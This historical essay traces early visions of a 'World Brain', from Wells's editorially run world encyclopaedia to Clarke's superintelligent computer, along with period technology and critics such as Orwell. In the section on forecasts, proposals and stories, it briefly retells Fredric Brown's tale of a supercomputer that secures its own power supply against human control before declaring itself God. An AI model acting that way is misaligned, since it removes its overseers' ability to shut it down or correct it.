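# Early forecasts of a thinking machine that would help solve the world's problems, from H. G. Wells to Arthur C. Clarke

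## The writers, the machines they knew and what counts as a forecast

Between 1936 and the early 1970s, several writers and scientists in Britain and the United States expected people to gather the world's knowledge into one system. Some expected that system to become a machine cleverer than any person, which people could consult about war, poverty and government. The best-known name for the idea is the World Brain, which two English authors used differently. H. G. Wells (1866–1946), the novelist and social reformer, meant a worldwide organisation of scholars, universities and files, without a thinking machine. Arthur C. Clarke (1917–2008), a science-fiction writer who had studied physics at King's College London, used the name for a superintelligent computer, one that greatly exceeds human intellectual performance in nearly every field. According to later accounts, Clarke forecast a World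 Library by about 2000 and the World Brain by about 2100.

Clarke's book came out twenty-six years after Wells's first lecture on the subject. Engineers built the first electronic computers in between, and much of the difference between the two men's ideas comes from the equipment each of them knew.

### From microfilm to transistors, 1936 to 1968

Wells presented his plan at the Royal Institution in London on 20 November 1936. The journal *Nature* printed the lecture eight days later, according to the University of Illinois Library's *The Idea of a World Encyclopedia* (2016). He repeated the argument at a congress on documentation in Paris in August 1937 and to American audiences that autumn, then collected the texts in *World Brain* (1938).

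The newest information technology Wells could point to was microfilm. In the American lecture he reported that the British Museum was filming its 4,000 books from before 1550, and he thought any student would soon be able to examine any book at home with a projector. Film stored pages cheaply but didn't help anyone find them. Libraries relied on card indexes for that, and large offices used punched cards, which a machine sorted by the position of the holes.

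Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had coordinated American scientific research during the war, gave figures for this equipment in *As We May Think* (1945), an essay for *The Atlantic Monthly*. Microfilm could shrink a page twentyfold in each direction, to a four-hundredth of its area, and still give a clear image when enlarged. Selecting machines went through a few hundred cards a minute, roughly the speed card sorters had already reached in the 1930s. Bush's example of a job too big for them was matching one set of fingerprints against five million on file. At 300 cards a minute, that search would take more than eleven days of continuous running.

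Bush's remedy was the memex, an imaginary desk that would hold a person's whole library on film and let the owner link any item to any other. He expected machines to take over repetitive thinking, including drawing conclusions from premises by formal logic, but he also wrote that "for mature thought there is no mechanical substitute". The magazine *LIFE* nevertheless captioned the logic device "Thinking machine" in its illustrated version of his essay.

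The public learned of electronic computers within months. In February 1946 the University of Pennsylvania showed the press ENIAC, which filled a large room and contained about 18,000 valves, the glass tubes that switched its currents. Journalists took to calling such machines giant brains, and in 1949 the American writer Edmund Berkeley used the nickname in the title of his book, *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*. *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer* describes how, in Britain, the mathematician Alan Turing had drawn up a complete design for a computer, the ACE, with circuits, specimen programs and a cost estimate. He then moved to Manchester University, where engineers had built the first stored-program computer, which kept its instructions in the same memory as its data and so could change tasks without rewiring.

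Alan Turing was working in Manchester when he published *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that made "Can machines think?" a respectable question. He put the memory of the Manchester machine at about 165,000 binary digits, or some 20 kilobytes, and the contents of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at two billion, about 12,000 times as much. Computers in 1950 could calculate far faster than any person, but they could not store a library, which was kept on film and paper. Anyone who imagined a single machine that both held the world's knowledge and reasoned about it was combining two technologies that had little to do with each other at the time.

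Artificial intelligence became a named field in 1956, at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes the field's history since the 1950s as a cycle of confident predictions and heavy investment followed by disappointment and lost funding. Clarke wrote *Profiles of the Future* during the first confident period. The book came out in 1962 and grew from essays he had begun for *Playboy* the year before.

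By then transistors, which were smaller, cooler and more reliable, had replaced valves in new computers. Memories were still tiny. The IBM 7090, one of the large scientific computers of the day, had a main memory of 32,768 words of 36 binary digits, about 150 kilobytes. That was seven times the Manchester figure, but by Turing's measure the *Britannica* would still have needed about 1,700 such memories. Magnetic tapes and discs held much more but were slower to access. The most ambitious system in service was SAGE, the American air-defence network, which still ran on valves. Campbell-Kelly dates it from 1949 to 1962 in *From the World Brain to the World Wide Web*.

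In October 1964, Burck (1964) told readers of the business magazine *Fortune*, in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, that the computer was the first invention to show something like human intelligence. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, published a paper on what he called the ultraintelligent machine, one that would far surpass humans in every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Clarke quoted Good at length in *The Mind of the Machine* (1968), an essay for the December 1968 issue of *Playboy*. He called the computers of his day "mechanical morons" and thought nobody was close to building one that could pass for a person in open conversation, but he was confident about the long run.

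### Forecasts, proposals and stories

These works make different kinds of claim. A forecast states that something will happen, usually by some date. A proposal states that people should build something. A story describes what might happen if that thing existed.

Anyone judging these writers decades later has to judge forecasts, proposals and stories differently. A forecast is wrong if what it predicts has not happened by the date it gives. A proposal may be good even if it comes to nothing for lack of money or interest, and it can be tested only if people build the thing and see whether it does what the proposer promised. Because a story sets no date, a critic can ask only whether its consequences follow from its premise.

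Turing's 1950 paper contains a forecast in the ordinary sense, because he named a time by which machines would do well in a test of conversation. But his friend Robin Gandy said that Turing intended the paper less as a contribution to philosophy than as propaganda, to make philosophers and scientists take the possibility of thinking machines seriously. Wells's 1936 lecture is a proposal, which he called "a perfectly sane, sound and practicable proposal". Fredric Brown's very short tale of 1954 is a story in which people ask a supercomputer whether there is a God. It first makes sure that no human controls its power supply, and then answers that now there is. Clarke retells the tale at the end of his *Playboy* essay.

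Armstrong and Sotala, who studied the record of AI predictions, similarly distinguish timelines, scenarios and plans. They count a plan as a conditional prediction because whoever proposes it claims that it will reach its goal if carried out. That seems right, and it means that a proposal can be criticised even if nobody has acted on it. The Dartmouth workshop document was both a proposal and a prediction, since its organisers were asking for money but also expected about ten people to make a significant advance in a single summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) treats the conference as a prediction, one of five it examines in detail.

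Within a year, Wells went from proposing a World Encyclopaedia to forecasting one. By the autumn of 1937 he was telling American audiences that his scheme was "a forecast, however inaccurate and insufficient", and that the organisation might be at work within "a lifetime or so". He had told the Paris congress that the process was about as inevitable as anything in human affairs. Yet in the American lecture he also said that the institution must appear if a world community was ever to come about, and that the alternative was social dissolution or the end of the species. On that reading, the absence of a World Encyclopaedia in later decades would not refute him, since he had never ruled out the alternative. He was mainly promoting a scheme, and calling it inevitable helped him do so.

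Clarke is harder to place because he denied that he was forecasting. In the introduction to his book, which the blog post *Quotes* (2025) reproduces from the 1999 edition, he calls detailed prediction impossible and says that he wants only to "define the boundaries within which possible futures must lie". His concern is "with what, not with when". Such a claim is cautious about dates but otherwise very bold, and only a proof that the thing cannot exist would overturn it. *On examining Preposterous! futures* (2015), a post on the futures research blog The Voroscope, distinguishes plausible futures, which could happen on present understanding, from possible ones, which might happen given knowledge that nobody has yet. Clarke was mostly writing about possible futures in this sense.

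He did not keep to the rule. In the same paragraph as the disclaimer, he supposes that people can achieve any feat within a hundred years if they can achieve it at all. In the paragraph before, he reviews the dates in his first novel, written in 1947. The novel had the first probe hitting the Moon in 1959, which was exactly right, but it put people in orbit in 1970 and on the Moon in 1978, both nine years too late. The book containing these paragraphs also has a "Chart of the Future", which Worlds Without End lists among its contents, with dates for future inventions.

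His publishers paid even less attention to the distinction between the possible and the probable. An advertisement for *Profiles of the Future* offered "an amazing forecast of the most probable world of tomorrow" and told buyers that this was how people would actually live in 2100. In his 1999 foreword, Clarke insists that the subject was the limits of the possible, not the probable.

It is also unclear how much of the introduction dates from 1962. Clarke revised the book several times, and the text in *Quotes* mentions a death in 1989, so he must have reworked at least part of it. His three laws also developed over time. In the first edition, only the one about elderly scientists who declare things impossible was called "Clarke's Law", according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Clarke's Laws*. It is fair to hold Clarke to the dates on his chart, since he chose to print them, but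 they were not what he cared about most.

Other people who wrote about the future in the 1960s were just as wary of prophecy. *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), the first report of a commission of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, offered "alternative futures" for people to choose between. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives similar advice about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It recommends that governments treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, rather than plan around a single date. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, and the researchers directed, checked and revised their work.

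### Four questions for every writer

The same four questions apply to every writer from Wells to Clarke: what does the system consist of, does it think, who controls it, and when does it arrive?

Bush's memex is a convenient case because he described it so definitely. It consists of a desk, a stock of film, some levers and a keyboard. The owner controls it and decides which items belong together. The desk stores the links but does not think. Bush gave no date for the memex. He kept to devices that people already had or were developing, because he thought prophecy has substance when it extends what is known.

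Few of the others are as clear, and readers tend to fill the gaps with ideas from their own time. The University of Illinois Library, for instance, sees something like the World Wide Web or a version of Wikipedia in Wells's lecture. Wells's proposal resembles them in its aim of opening knowledge to everyone, but much less in its makeup, because he wanted permanent editorial boards and a professional staff, working with the approval of leading authorities in each subject.

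A system's ability to think is separate from how much information it stores, and both are separate from who controls it. Readers of even a perfect library have to work out the answers for themselves, while a reasoning machine may store very little, as the Manchester computer did. Brown's computer is frightening because it stops people from switching it off, and an equally clever machine that people could still switch off would make a different story.

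The date comes last because it means little until the other answers are known. Present-day forecasters have the same problem. Sarma and colleagues find that much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from people defining it differently, or from one person dating the invention and another its spread through the economy. Even allowing for these differences, people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different dates.

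## Wells's World Brain: a permanent encyclopaedia run by people

Wells described in detail what his system would consist of, but his description changed between lectures. In 1936 he presented the World Encyclopaedia mainly as a reader would meet it, as a row of volumes at home, at a neighbour's or in a public library. A year later he told American audiences that the volumes were only the published part. The essential encyclopaedia, he said, was an organisation with "its files and its conference rooms" at the core, and he called this the material beginning of a World Brain.

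He wanted it because he thought experts already knew much of what governments needed, but nobody had put that knowledge together. One of his examples was Franklin Roosevelt, who became President in the middle of the Depression and appealed to the universities for guidance. In Wells's account, they had nothing thought out to give him, so he went from one adviser to the next and experimented. Wells also imagined a dozen specialists beside a dozen ordinary men commuting to the City. The commuters would all know much the same things, while each specialist would know something different, like a piece of a jigsaw puzzle. The specialists would become more valuable as a group as someone fitted more of the pieces together. He did not want them to govern, and thought the commuters would do just as well in a hotel fire.

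### From the laboratory to the bookshelf

Groups of authorities in each subject would begin by choosing the books, articles and statements that best expressed what people in their field knew. Wells guessed that this "key bibliography" would run to ten or twenty thousand items. A general editorial board and a board for each department of knowledge would then find premises, hire a literary staff and start condensing this material. The boards would be permanent because the encyclopaedia would never be finished.

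The staff would write little themselves. Wells disliked the usual practice of commissioning hurried articles from a few star contributors and leaving the rest to compilers of uneven quality. If somebody had already stated a thing clearly, he saw no reason to have an inferior writer paraphrase it. The editors would obtain the copyrights, select the best passages and persuade leading people in the field to shorten, expand or simplify what they had already published.

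Once the organisation was running, universities, research institutes and statistical bureaux would keep supplying it with results. Wells added other sources in a September 1937 address to the education section of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, where he showed a large chart of learning from infancy onwards. In the chart's last stage, adults add to human experience through their own work. Wells included industrialists, lawyers, explorers and statesmen in this group, as well as scientists. Arrows led from their results to the encyclopaedia, where "specialised editors and summarists" would sort the material, summarise it and compare it with what they had on file.

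From these files the staff would produce what Wells called the Standard Encyclopaedia, for libraries, schools, newspaper offices and ministries. Wells put its length at "twenty or thirty or forty" volumes, though the publisher's description of a modern edition of Wells gives about forty. The staff would replace the volumes one by one, often where knowledge changed quickly and seldom where it was stable. They would also condense the contents into textbooks and short reference works. Schools had a particular need for brevity, because Wells estimated that a child could spend at most six hours a week learning facts about the world, for forty weeks a year over ten years, or 2,400 hours in all.

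A reader who wanted more than the summary could follow its references to the primary sources. In 1936 Wells did not explain how the reader would get them, which presumably meant finding a library that held them. By August 1937 he was relying on microfilm. A film of a document took up an inch or so, weighed little more than a letter and could go to anyone with a projector. The central institution would keep film copies and an index to everything people had recorded, which a large permanent staff would keep improving. Wells called the result "a complete planetary memory for all mankind" and saw no practical obstacle to it. He was right that film made copying easy, but he said little about the indexing, which required somebody to examine each item and decide where it belonged.

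As corresponding associates of the organisation, specialists could also criticise how the finished text presented their subject and propose amendments. Wells expected the arguments to produce a great many pamphlets, which he thought would be healthy. He hoped that this work would replace much of the lecturing, tutoring and examining that took up professors' time.

Comparing rival views was the hardest part of the editors' work. Wells thought that many disputes were about words, and that people would find they agreed once someone set their statements side by side. A week after the lecture, The Spectator (1936), a London weekly, objected that the natural sciences had an agreed body of knowledge but social questions had none. It argued that the encyclopaedia could hardly just transcribe the Nazi, Japanese, British, American and Communist views of society, so its authors would end up writing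 a polemic. Wells (1936), in *Mr. Wells's Encyclopaedia*, a letter to the magazine, replied that he wanted exactly that transcription, so that readers could see the views plainly against "the broad facts of social biology". This doesn't fully answer the objection, because somebody still has to decide what those facts are. In America he more or less accepted the charge of bias, saying that the editors would treat myths as myths, resist national vanity and take the side of the coming world community.

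Critics from the book world were harsher. Steinberg (1951), in *Encyclopaedias*, called the scheme absurd and thought anyone in the trade would reject it because the number of volumes was so vague. He also thought Wells's "anti-religious and anti-semitic attitude" would have driven away every serious scholar, and gave as an example his claim that the encyclopaedia would leave out the history of Palestine. But the remark Steinberg quotes comes from Wells's defence of his proposals for schools, where he wanted much less biblical history. Wells nowhere excluded Palestine from the encyclopaedia. Still, scholars who had spent their lives on the subject and knew how he dismissed it would have had reason to wonder how his editors would treat it.

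### Cortex, ganglia and nerves

Wells compared the encyclopaedia to a brain in some anatomical detail. In the American lecture, the encyclopaedic organisation corresponds to the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain, on which memory, perception and thought depend. Universities and research institutes are ganglia, the clusters of nerve cells that handle signals outside the brain. Wells thought that the world had plenty of ganglia but nothing to co-ordinate them. Books, schools and the press carry the digested results outwards, as nerves do, although he also wrote of "informing tentacles" reaching every intelligent person. He told the Paris congress that the finished cortex would give humanity a memory and a perception of current reality. The memory is clearly the index and the films, and the perception is presumably the stream of new results and surveys.

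Wells did not always match theParts of the brain to the same things in society. In the 1936 lecture, America's universities and experts were the cerebrum, though a badly co-ordinated one. He compared the human species to a man with an excellent brain whose damaged lower centres made him jerk about and say foolish things, though he knew better all the time. In this account, sound thinking failed to reach the muscles. By 1937, the cortex itself was missing. Wells proposed the same remedy both times, which suggests that he used the anatomy to explain a plan he had already made.

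People do all the reasoning in the World Brain. Editors and specialists handle any work that calls for judgement, from choosing an extract to reconciling two theories. The equipment consists of printing presses, cameras to copy pages and projectors to enlarge them, with the post and the radio to spread the results. In the preface to the 1938 book, Wells asks for "a widespread world intelligence conscious of itself". He seems to have meant an educated public that shares its knowledge and is aware of doing so, rather than the artificial mind a modern reader may imagine. He contrasts this intelligence there with dictators, oligarchic parties and class rule.

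Wells said that the organisation might also be a network, which would centralise "mentally but perhaps not physically". Editors in different cities could work from a common index towards a common summary, and several countries could hold complete sets of the files. His main reason for spreading them out was war. A single archive would be as vulnerable as a human head, whereas film copies in Peru, China, Iceland and Central Africa would protect the contents if any one building were lost.

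He was less sure about this than the phrase suggests. He told the Paris congress that the organisation had to be centralised and uniform, and later in the American lecture he gave it "a local habitat and a world-wide range", which sounds like a headquarters. Copying the files also doesn't spread the decisions about what goes into them, since the staff of an archive in Iceland could preserve every summary without having a say in any of them.

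### Promoters, owners and the choice of English

Wells proposed to start with a pressure group, an Encyclopaedia Society, which would ask for an encyclopaedia, get as many people as possible to ask for one, and then survey the existing material. Wells himself would play almost no part. A journalist had obtained a memorandum he had sent to friends and announced that Wells, at seventy, would write a new encyclopaedia by himself. Wells told the Royal Institution that he was asking for the encyclopaedia only as an ordinary intelligent man who needed it, and that after that they could leave him out.

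Wells expected trouble as soon as the Society created a demand. Publishers might rush out some "vamped-up miscellany" and persuade unworldly professors to lend their names to it. Salesmen might sign up eminent contributors in advance and use the copyrights to block the real project. Cults and propagandists would try to capture or buy it. Some of the early promoters might treat the organisation as their own property and "make a group or a gang of it".

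Wells proposed no charter, election or limit on terms of office to guard against these promoters. He said only that recognising the danger was halfway to averting it. In America he defended the omission, arguing that a constitution written too early might create a rigid institution just good enough to prevent a better one, and that it was wiser to start at several separate points and let the project grow. This is sensible advice for an experiment, but it is less suited to the monopoly Wells wanted. He expected the encyclopaedia to control most of the original sources of information and to collect revenue from them on a scale beyond any private publisher. As that revenue grew, an ambitious promoter would have more to gain by taking over.

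Rayward (1999) argues in *H.G. Wells's Idea of a World Brain* that the World Brain belongs to a way of thinking that entails social repression and control. Wells spoke of "a system of mental control about the globe", and in the preface he called the World Brain "ruling". But he also said that it would direct without tyranny, rejected any "knowledge dictatorship", and insisted in his letter to The Spectator that he wanted knowledge open to every class. He seems to have been sincere. Still, a body that supplied the standard facts to every school and newspaper, and owned most of the sources, could do great harm without censoring anyone, and Wells offered no way for outsiders to correct it.

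He had not worked out the question of language either. He thought the main text should be in one language and translated from there, because he had never heard of a successful encyclopaedia in several languages at once. He chose English because he considered it wider in range than German, more abundant and subtle than French, and more precise than Russian, and he denied that patriotism influenced the choice. His better reasons concerned the countries where English was spoken. He said that English-speaking communities offered the broadest base for the work, the frankest criticism and the most freedom from government interference. In December 1937 he told radio listeners across the Empire that English already joined more than three hundred million people, though he thought most of them read nothing better than the few books that came their way. He wanted cheaper postage for books and a Henry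 Ford to make knowledge as affordable as the motor car.

### How soon and how large

In the 1938 book, Wells described the timing of the World Encyclopaedia in loose terms and never named a calendar year. His terms vary with the text and with the part of the plan he was discussing.

| Text | What he expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Institution lecture, November 1936 | A World Encyclopaedia | No date |
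| Essay for the *Encyclopédie française*, August 1937 | Every individual can consult the whole human memory | "probably in a short time" |
| The same essay | The Permanent World Encyclopaedia exists | "in quite the near future" |
| Paris speech, August 1937 | A worldwide process of mental organisation | As inevitable as anything can be; no date |
| British Association address, September 1937 | Results flow into a central encyclopaedia | No date |
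| American lecture, autumn 1937 | Any student can examine any document with a projector | "close at hand" |
| The same lecture | The World Brain is recognisably at work | "within a lifetime", or "a lifetime or so" |
| The same lecture | Thousands of people order and digest knowledge for every one in 1937, and nobody is illiterate | "In a few score years" |
| Radio talk, December 1937 | Up-to-date lists of the best books in every large group of subjects | "in a little while" |
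| Preface, 1938 | A World Brain | No date; "not an impossible undertaking" |

The essay's date is slightly uncertain. According to a heading in the book, it first appeared in *Harper's Magazine* in April 1937, but Monoskop's *H. G. Wells*, a list of his publications on the subject, identifies the *Harper's* piece as a reprint of the Royal Institution lecture.

A score is twenty, so "a few score years" after 1937 points to the end of the twentieth century or later. Wells was much more impatient about film, which he had seen working, than about the staff, who still had to be recruited and trained. In August he placed the encyclopaedia itself in the near future, but by the autumn he placed it a lifetime or so away. The two forecasts are consistent if he expected the institution to open soon and take decades to do its full work, but he never explained it that way. In the December broadcast he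 complained that the newest encyclopaedia in his study dated from 1929 and that there was no sign of another in English. He set no date for the Encyclopaedia Society, the key bibliography or the first edition.

Wells could make more exact forecasts when he had evidence. Over lunch in the autumn of 1937, he and Roosevelt agreed that the danger of a world war would approach its peak between 1939 and 1940.

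His claim that the process was inevitable was less well supported. In Paris he argued that the world "has to pull its mind together", but that describes what people need, and people often fail to get what they need. Wells himself said after the American tour that he was like a man planning an ark when the rain had already begun. The preface's claim that the undertaking was immense but possible is easier to defend.

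Wells expected the encyclopaedia to serve a world community of some 2,000 million educated people, with a teacher for every dozen children, but he did not estimate how many editors it would need or what it would cost. Earlier encyclopaedias had involved sums of about a million pounds. His would need capital before it earned anything, and he saw no reason why backers should not provide it. He noted that a battleship cost £8 million and that Britain could raise an extra £400 million for armaments with hardly any effect on the Stock Exchange. These figures show that a rich country could have afforded the scheme, but not that any government or investor wanted to pay for it. Wells himself thought that persuading busy, individualistic scholars to take part would be harder than finding the money.

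### The Paris congress and what followed

Librarians, archivists and engineers were already developing a field they called documentation, the collecting and indexing of records of every kind. It was the nearest thing to a trial of Wells's idea, and it had started without him. The field's first world congress met in Paris from 16 to 21 August 1937. The fullest account of the proceedings is *Bericht über den Weltkongress der Dokumentation Paris, 16.-21. August 1937* by Juchhoff, a member of the Nazi government's delegation, who counted about 350 participants from 45 countries. Micro-Histories' *Shared access*, a history of microfilm, gives more than 450 delegates and names the film manufacturer Eastman Kodak as a co-sponsor.

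The delegates had 91 papers to discuss, in a printed volume of 344 pages. They spent one day on each of five subjects, from the production of documents to a world network of documentation centres. Watson Davis, who led the American delegation, argued for microfilm. He said that if the main libraries copied documents on request, in one format and at similar prices, they would merge into one world library without losing their separate identities. Juchhoff found Davis's opening lecture too technical. Hugo Krüss, director-general of the Prussian State Library and leader of the German delegation, spoke at the same session on the mastery of knowledge. He warned the audience not to expect too much, saying that documentation could assist intellectual creation but could not replace it.

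Wells spoke on 20 August and told the delegates that they were making the beginning of a world brain. The next day they passed about twenty resolutions with more modest aims, such as a standard layout for technical papers, common rules for alphabetical catalogues, a general list of specialist bibliographies and the use of microfilm. These were useful steps towards the index Wells wanted, but none of the resolutions Juchhoff describes provided for anyone to summarise the documents or compare their contents. Wells recognised the difference between assembling knowledge and digesting it. He told his American audiences that going from one to the other was only a step, though "a considerable and difficult step".

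Even the assembling led to a quarrel over who should be in charge. According to Juchhoff, the French wanted a new international organisation based in Paris, while the British and Dutch, backed by the Germans, preferred to build on the existing institute in The Hague. The committee privately decided in favour of The Hague, and most of the delegates never noticed. The specialists divided along national lines even though their dispute was about indexing, not theology or economics. Wells had assumed that the editors of a World Encyclopaedia would make much harder decisions together.

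The congress received favourable press in America. Science News ran *Documentation Congress Step toward Making "World Brain"* (1937), but the magazine belonged to Science Service, which Davis directed. Wells had no hopes of the League of Nations, and joked that the thought of a World Encyclopaedia would give its committee on intellectual co-operation heart failure. He thought the committee had done little beyond acquiring premises and some paid staff.

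War then disrupted the movement. Wells spoke at another international documentation conference, in Oxford and London in September 1938, but Muddiman (2013) says people remember it mainly because it coincided with the Munich crisis. The Paris delegates had accepted a German invitation to hold their next world congress in Germany in 1940, probably in Frankfurt, but by that year Germany was at war with Britain and France.

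One writer, Reginald Arthur Smith, took up the proposal as a practical problem. His *Towards a Living Encyclopaedia: A Contribution to Mr Wells's New Encyclopaedism*, published in London in 1941, suggested ways of carrying it out. Five years after the Royal Institution lecture, the scheme was still at the stage of suggestions. Microfilm made more progress, and after the war UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for education and science, began microfilming projects that drew on the debates in Paris, according to Micro-Histories.

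## Wells's claim that shared knowledge would bring peace

Wells wanted a World Encyclopaedia mainly because he thought it would help to prevent another great war. He argued for this in several lectures without setting the argument out in order, but it amounts to this:

1. Fast travel, instant communication and modern weapons have turned the world into one community with the means to destroy itself.
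2. The people who govern it act in ignorance of things that somebody already knows.
3. If people everywhere trusted a common account of reality, they would come to have common purposes.
4. So the world cannot have lasting peace without a World Encyclopaedia.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because even if an encyclopaedia would give people common purposes, something else might too. In his American lecture, Wells tried to rule out other remedies, including the League of Nations, socialism, Christianity and currency reform. He found some truth in each but thought none was adequate alone, which leaves open whether several together might work.

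Wells varied in how much he claimed for his encyclopaedia. In 1936 he told the Royal Institution that it would not alone solve any of the world's great problems, but that without it there was "no hope whatever" of more than accidental and passing relief. A year later he told Americans that the world's scattered knowledge, properly ordered and spread, would probably "suffice to solve all the mighty difficulties of our age". The publisher of a modern edition of Wells follows the bolder version, in which the encyclopaedia would "lead to world peace". The cautious version is easier to defend, because a war between two countries that both used the encyclopaedia would not refute it.

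### One community, badly informed

Wells had good evidence that faster travel had brought the world's people within easier reach of one another. By 1937 a traveller could circle the world in the time it had taken to travel from New York to Washington in 1800, and bombers could reach large populations at barely an hour's notice. He concluded that only a world authority could control the air, and that this authority would have to grow into a federal world state with its own system of money. Eight years later, the atomic bomb made the danger far greater than he had described.

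People who can bomb each other share a danger, but they don't necessarily share a loyalty or a government, and they may respond by building more bombers. Wells thought the United States showed how a scattered population could become a real community. He said Europeans had expected it to break up, but the railway and the printing press had given it a common mind. He left out the Civil War, which Americans fought even though they had railways, newspapers and a common language in 1861. The Union survived because its armies won.

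Wells's main evidence of ignorance in government was the Versailles peace conference of 1919, which he thought had used only a very small fraction of the political and economic wisdom available. He credited the economist John Maynard Keynes with exposing this in *The Economic Consequences of the Peace*. But Keynes's own experience weakens Wells's argument, because he had attended the conference as the British Treasury's chief representative and the politicians overruled him, partly because they had promised their voters that Germany would pay. Wells could have replied that better-informed voters would not have wanted such a promise, and that this was one reason to put the encyclopaedia in schools as well as ministries.

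Roosevelt's appeal to the universities supports Wells even less, because the President needed new research. If the universities had no worked-out answer to give him, the editors of an encyclopaedia would have had none to assemble.

Wells also described a private meeting in London at which distinguished scientists despaired over the use of their inventions to injure people. They had no say in how others used their knowledge. Wells recognised this, and complained that all the world's universities had less influence on human affairs than one obstinate newspaper owner.

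### The Competent Receiver

Wells used the term "Competent Receiver" for a body fit to take charge of an industry, and eventually of world affairs, when the existing owners or rulers had failed. In law, a receiver is someone a court appoints to take charge of a bankrupt's property. In his address to the British Association, Wells complained that socialists wanted to take industries from private owners but had not devised anything that could run them better. In the preface to his 1938 book, he applied the same complaint to the government of the world. He wrote that the problem had occupied him for more than half his life, and that the World Brain offered the only clear hope of solving it.

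The phrase "Competent Receiver" did not catch on. An introduction to Wells's *The Open Conspiracy* (1928), published online by Project Gutenberg Australia, lists it among his less successful coinages. Wells's receiver was supposed to manage things, although he also wanted thoughtful readers. The Marginalian (2022), a website of literary essays, instead takes the Competent Receiver to be a person who reads the World Brain's output thoughtfully.

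He never explained how an encyclopaedia could do that. Its staff would summarise research rather than run railways, and in the preface he leaves the practical application to statesmen and administrators. He probably expected the encyclopaedia to educate a public and a civil service that could do the job together. In an article about his American tour, he called for educational work "to build up a competent receiver" and for a loyal civil service alongside it. But a receiver in a bankruptcy relies on a court that can force the owner to give up control, and no court had that power over the governments of 1938.

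Wells imagined a brutal solution in his novel *The Holy Terror* (1939). Ellis, in *H. G. Wells, World War II and the New World Order*, describes how its violent hero, Rud Whitlow, conquers the world while more civilised associates patiently develop the World Brain. Whitlow then stays in power as "Trustee for Humanity" until adult education has taught people to do without a leader. He becomes a tyrant, and his assassination allows scientists and technicians to take charge. Ellis thinks Wells was more outspoken about using absolute rule as a means to an end in the novel than in his non-fiction of the time, but adds that it can be read as an adventure story.

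A year later, in *The New World Order*, Wells rejected the idea of a dictator. He now thought that no single class, organisation or party could bring about the new order, and wanted voters to elect the best people regardless of party. The war encouraged him, because he thought evacuation and steep taxes had made Britain socialist in a couple of months. The poet T. S. Eliot, whom Ellis quotes, thought that anyone who staked everything on the near future, as Wells did, was "walking very near the edge of despair".

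### Orwell's objection and a disputed river

George Orwell (1941) attacked this faith in common sense in *Wells, Hitler and the World State*, published in *Horizon* that August, though he also said that thinking people of his age were in some sense Wells's own creation. He was reviewing Wells's recent newspaper articles rather than *World Brain*, but his objection applies to both. Wells had written early that year that Germany's air power was largely spent. By the time Orwell's essay came out, the German army had overrun the Balkans and invaded the Soviet Union.

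Orwell wrote that sensible people had agreed with Wells for decades but had no power, and that none of the five great military powers would consider submitting to a world state. He thought the energy that shapes the world comes from emotions such as racial pride, leader-worship and religious belief. Patriotism had kept Britain fighting, and the Russians were defending Holy Russia much more than any socialist ideal. He also argued that science did not make people reasonable, since Germany was more scientific than England and "far more barbarous". Germany already had much of what Wells had asked for, including planning, aeroplanes and state support for research.

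Wells had an answer to part of this objection, because he believed that loyalties were largely taught and that school history lessons produced the "crazy combative patriotism" that threatened civilisation. Schools in Nazi Germany certainly taught a false account of race and history, so its example does not show how people taught a true one would behave. Orwell conceded that a planned society under scientific control would probably prevail sooner or later.

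Orwell's criticism was stronger on how to achieve Wells's goal. A nationalist government that controls the schools can keep the encyclopaedia out of them. Wells had proposed that in regions of "exceptional violence" the organisation should make minor concessions and wait for a return to liberalism, but Germany's neighbours could not wait in 1941. Wells was also well informed and still misjudged the German army, which is evidence against his claim. Orwell blamed the mistake on a lifelong habit of thought, which more information might not have changed.

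Wells and Orwell had been on friendly terms that spring. According to Kultura Press' *Orwell's row with Wells* (2023), Wells gave Orwell supper in April 1941, and Orwell's wife Eileen invited Wells to dinner in return. The essay appeared after the invitation but before the dinner, where the two men quarrelled.

Two sides can be calm and well informed and still have conflicting interests. Suppose two states share a river that carries 10 cubic kilometres of water a year. The upstream state wants 7 for new farms, and the downstream state wants 7 for farms it already has. They agree on every measurable fact, including the encyclopaedia's figures for rainfall, flow, evaporation and crops, but together they still want 4 cubic kilometres more than the river carries.

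With the figures, engineers might find that storing water in the cool mountains instead of on the hot plain would save 1 cubic kilometre a year from evaporation and reduce the shortage to 3. But no measurement can settle which country should go without. One government may argue that the rain falls on its territory, and the other that its farmers have used the water for centuries. Each may understand the other's argument perfectly and still prefer its own. Better information could even make an agreement harder, if the upstream government learned exactly how much damage it could do by closing a dam.

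If the two states did agree to share the river's water equally, the upstream state would be tempted to keep more than its half in a dry year, so the downstream state would need a way to enforce the agreement. Wells saw the need for enforcement, and wanted his federal world state to protect natural resources from "national, class or individual appropriation". But the world state would still have to choose how to divide the river, and farmers and towns quarrel over water even within a single country.

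The river example is evidence against Wells's hope, in his essay for the *Encyclopédie française*, that a common ideology based on the encyclopaedia might dissolve "human conflict into unity". It is weaker evidence against his claim that peace needs an agreed account of the facts, since governments that disagreed about the flow would find it harder to share the water. But for that they need a joint survey of one river rather than an encyclopaedia of everything.

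### Central authority and room for dissent

Some of what Wells said about his proposed encyclopaedia would worry anyone who expected to disagree with its editors. In December 1937 he told radio listeners that with a great encyclopaedia English speakers "should all be of a mind", and that nothing on earth could stand against their thinking. In America he said he wanted "an intellectual authority sufficient to control and direct our collective life". When people objected that everyone would think alike, he asked whether they would also like every clock in a town to keep its own time. The comparison works for astronomy or medicine, but political questions often have no correct answer.

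Rayward, who found social repression and control in Wells's thinking, extends the criticism to later accounts of a world or global brain. He argues that they all rest on a kind of evolutionary determinism, in which a living super-organism is emerging from human society and ordinary people would have to subordinate their will, intelligence and interests to it. He calls this super-organism "neither tool nor prosthesis" and argues that it may come to express totalitarian values.

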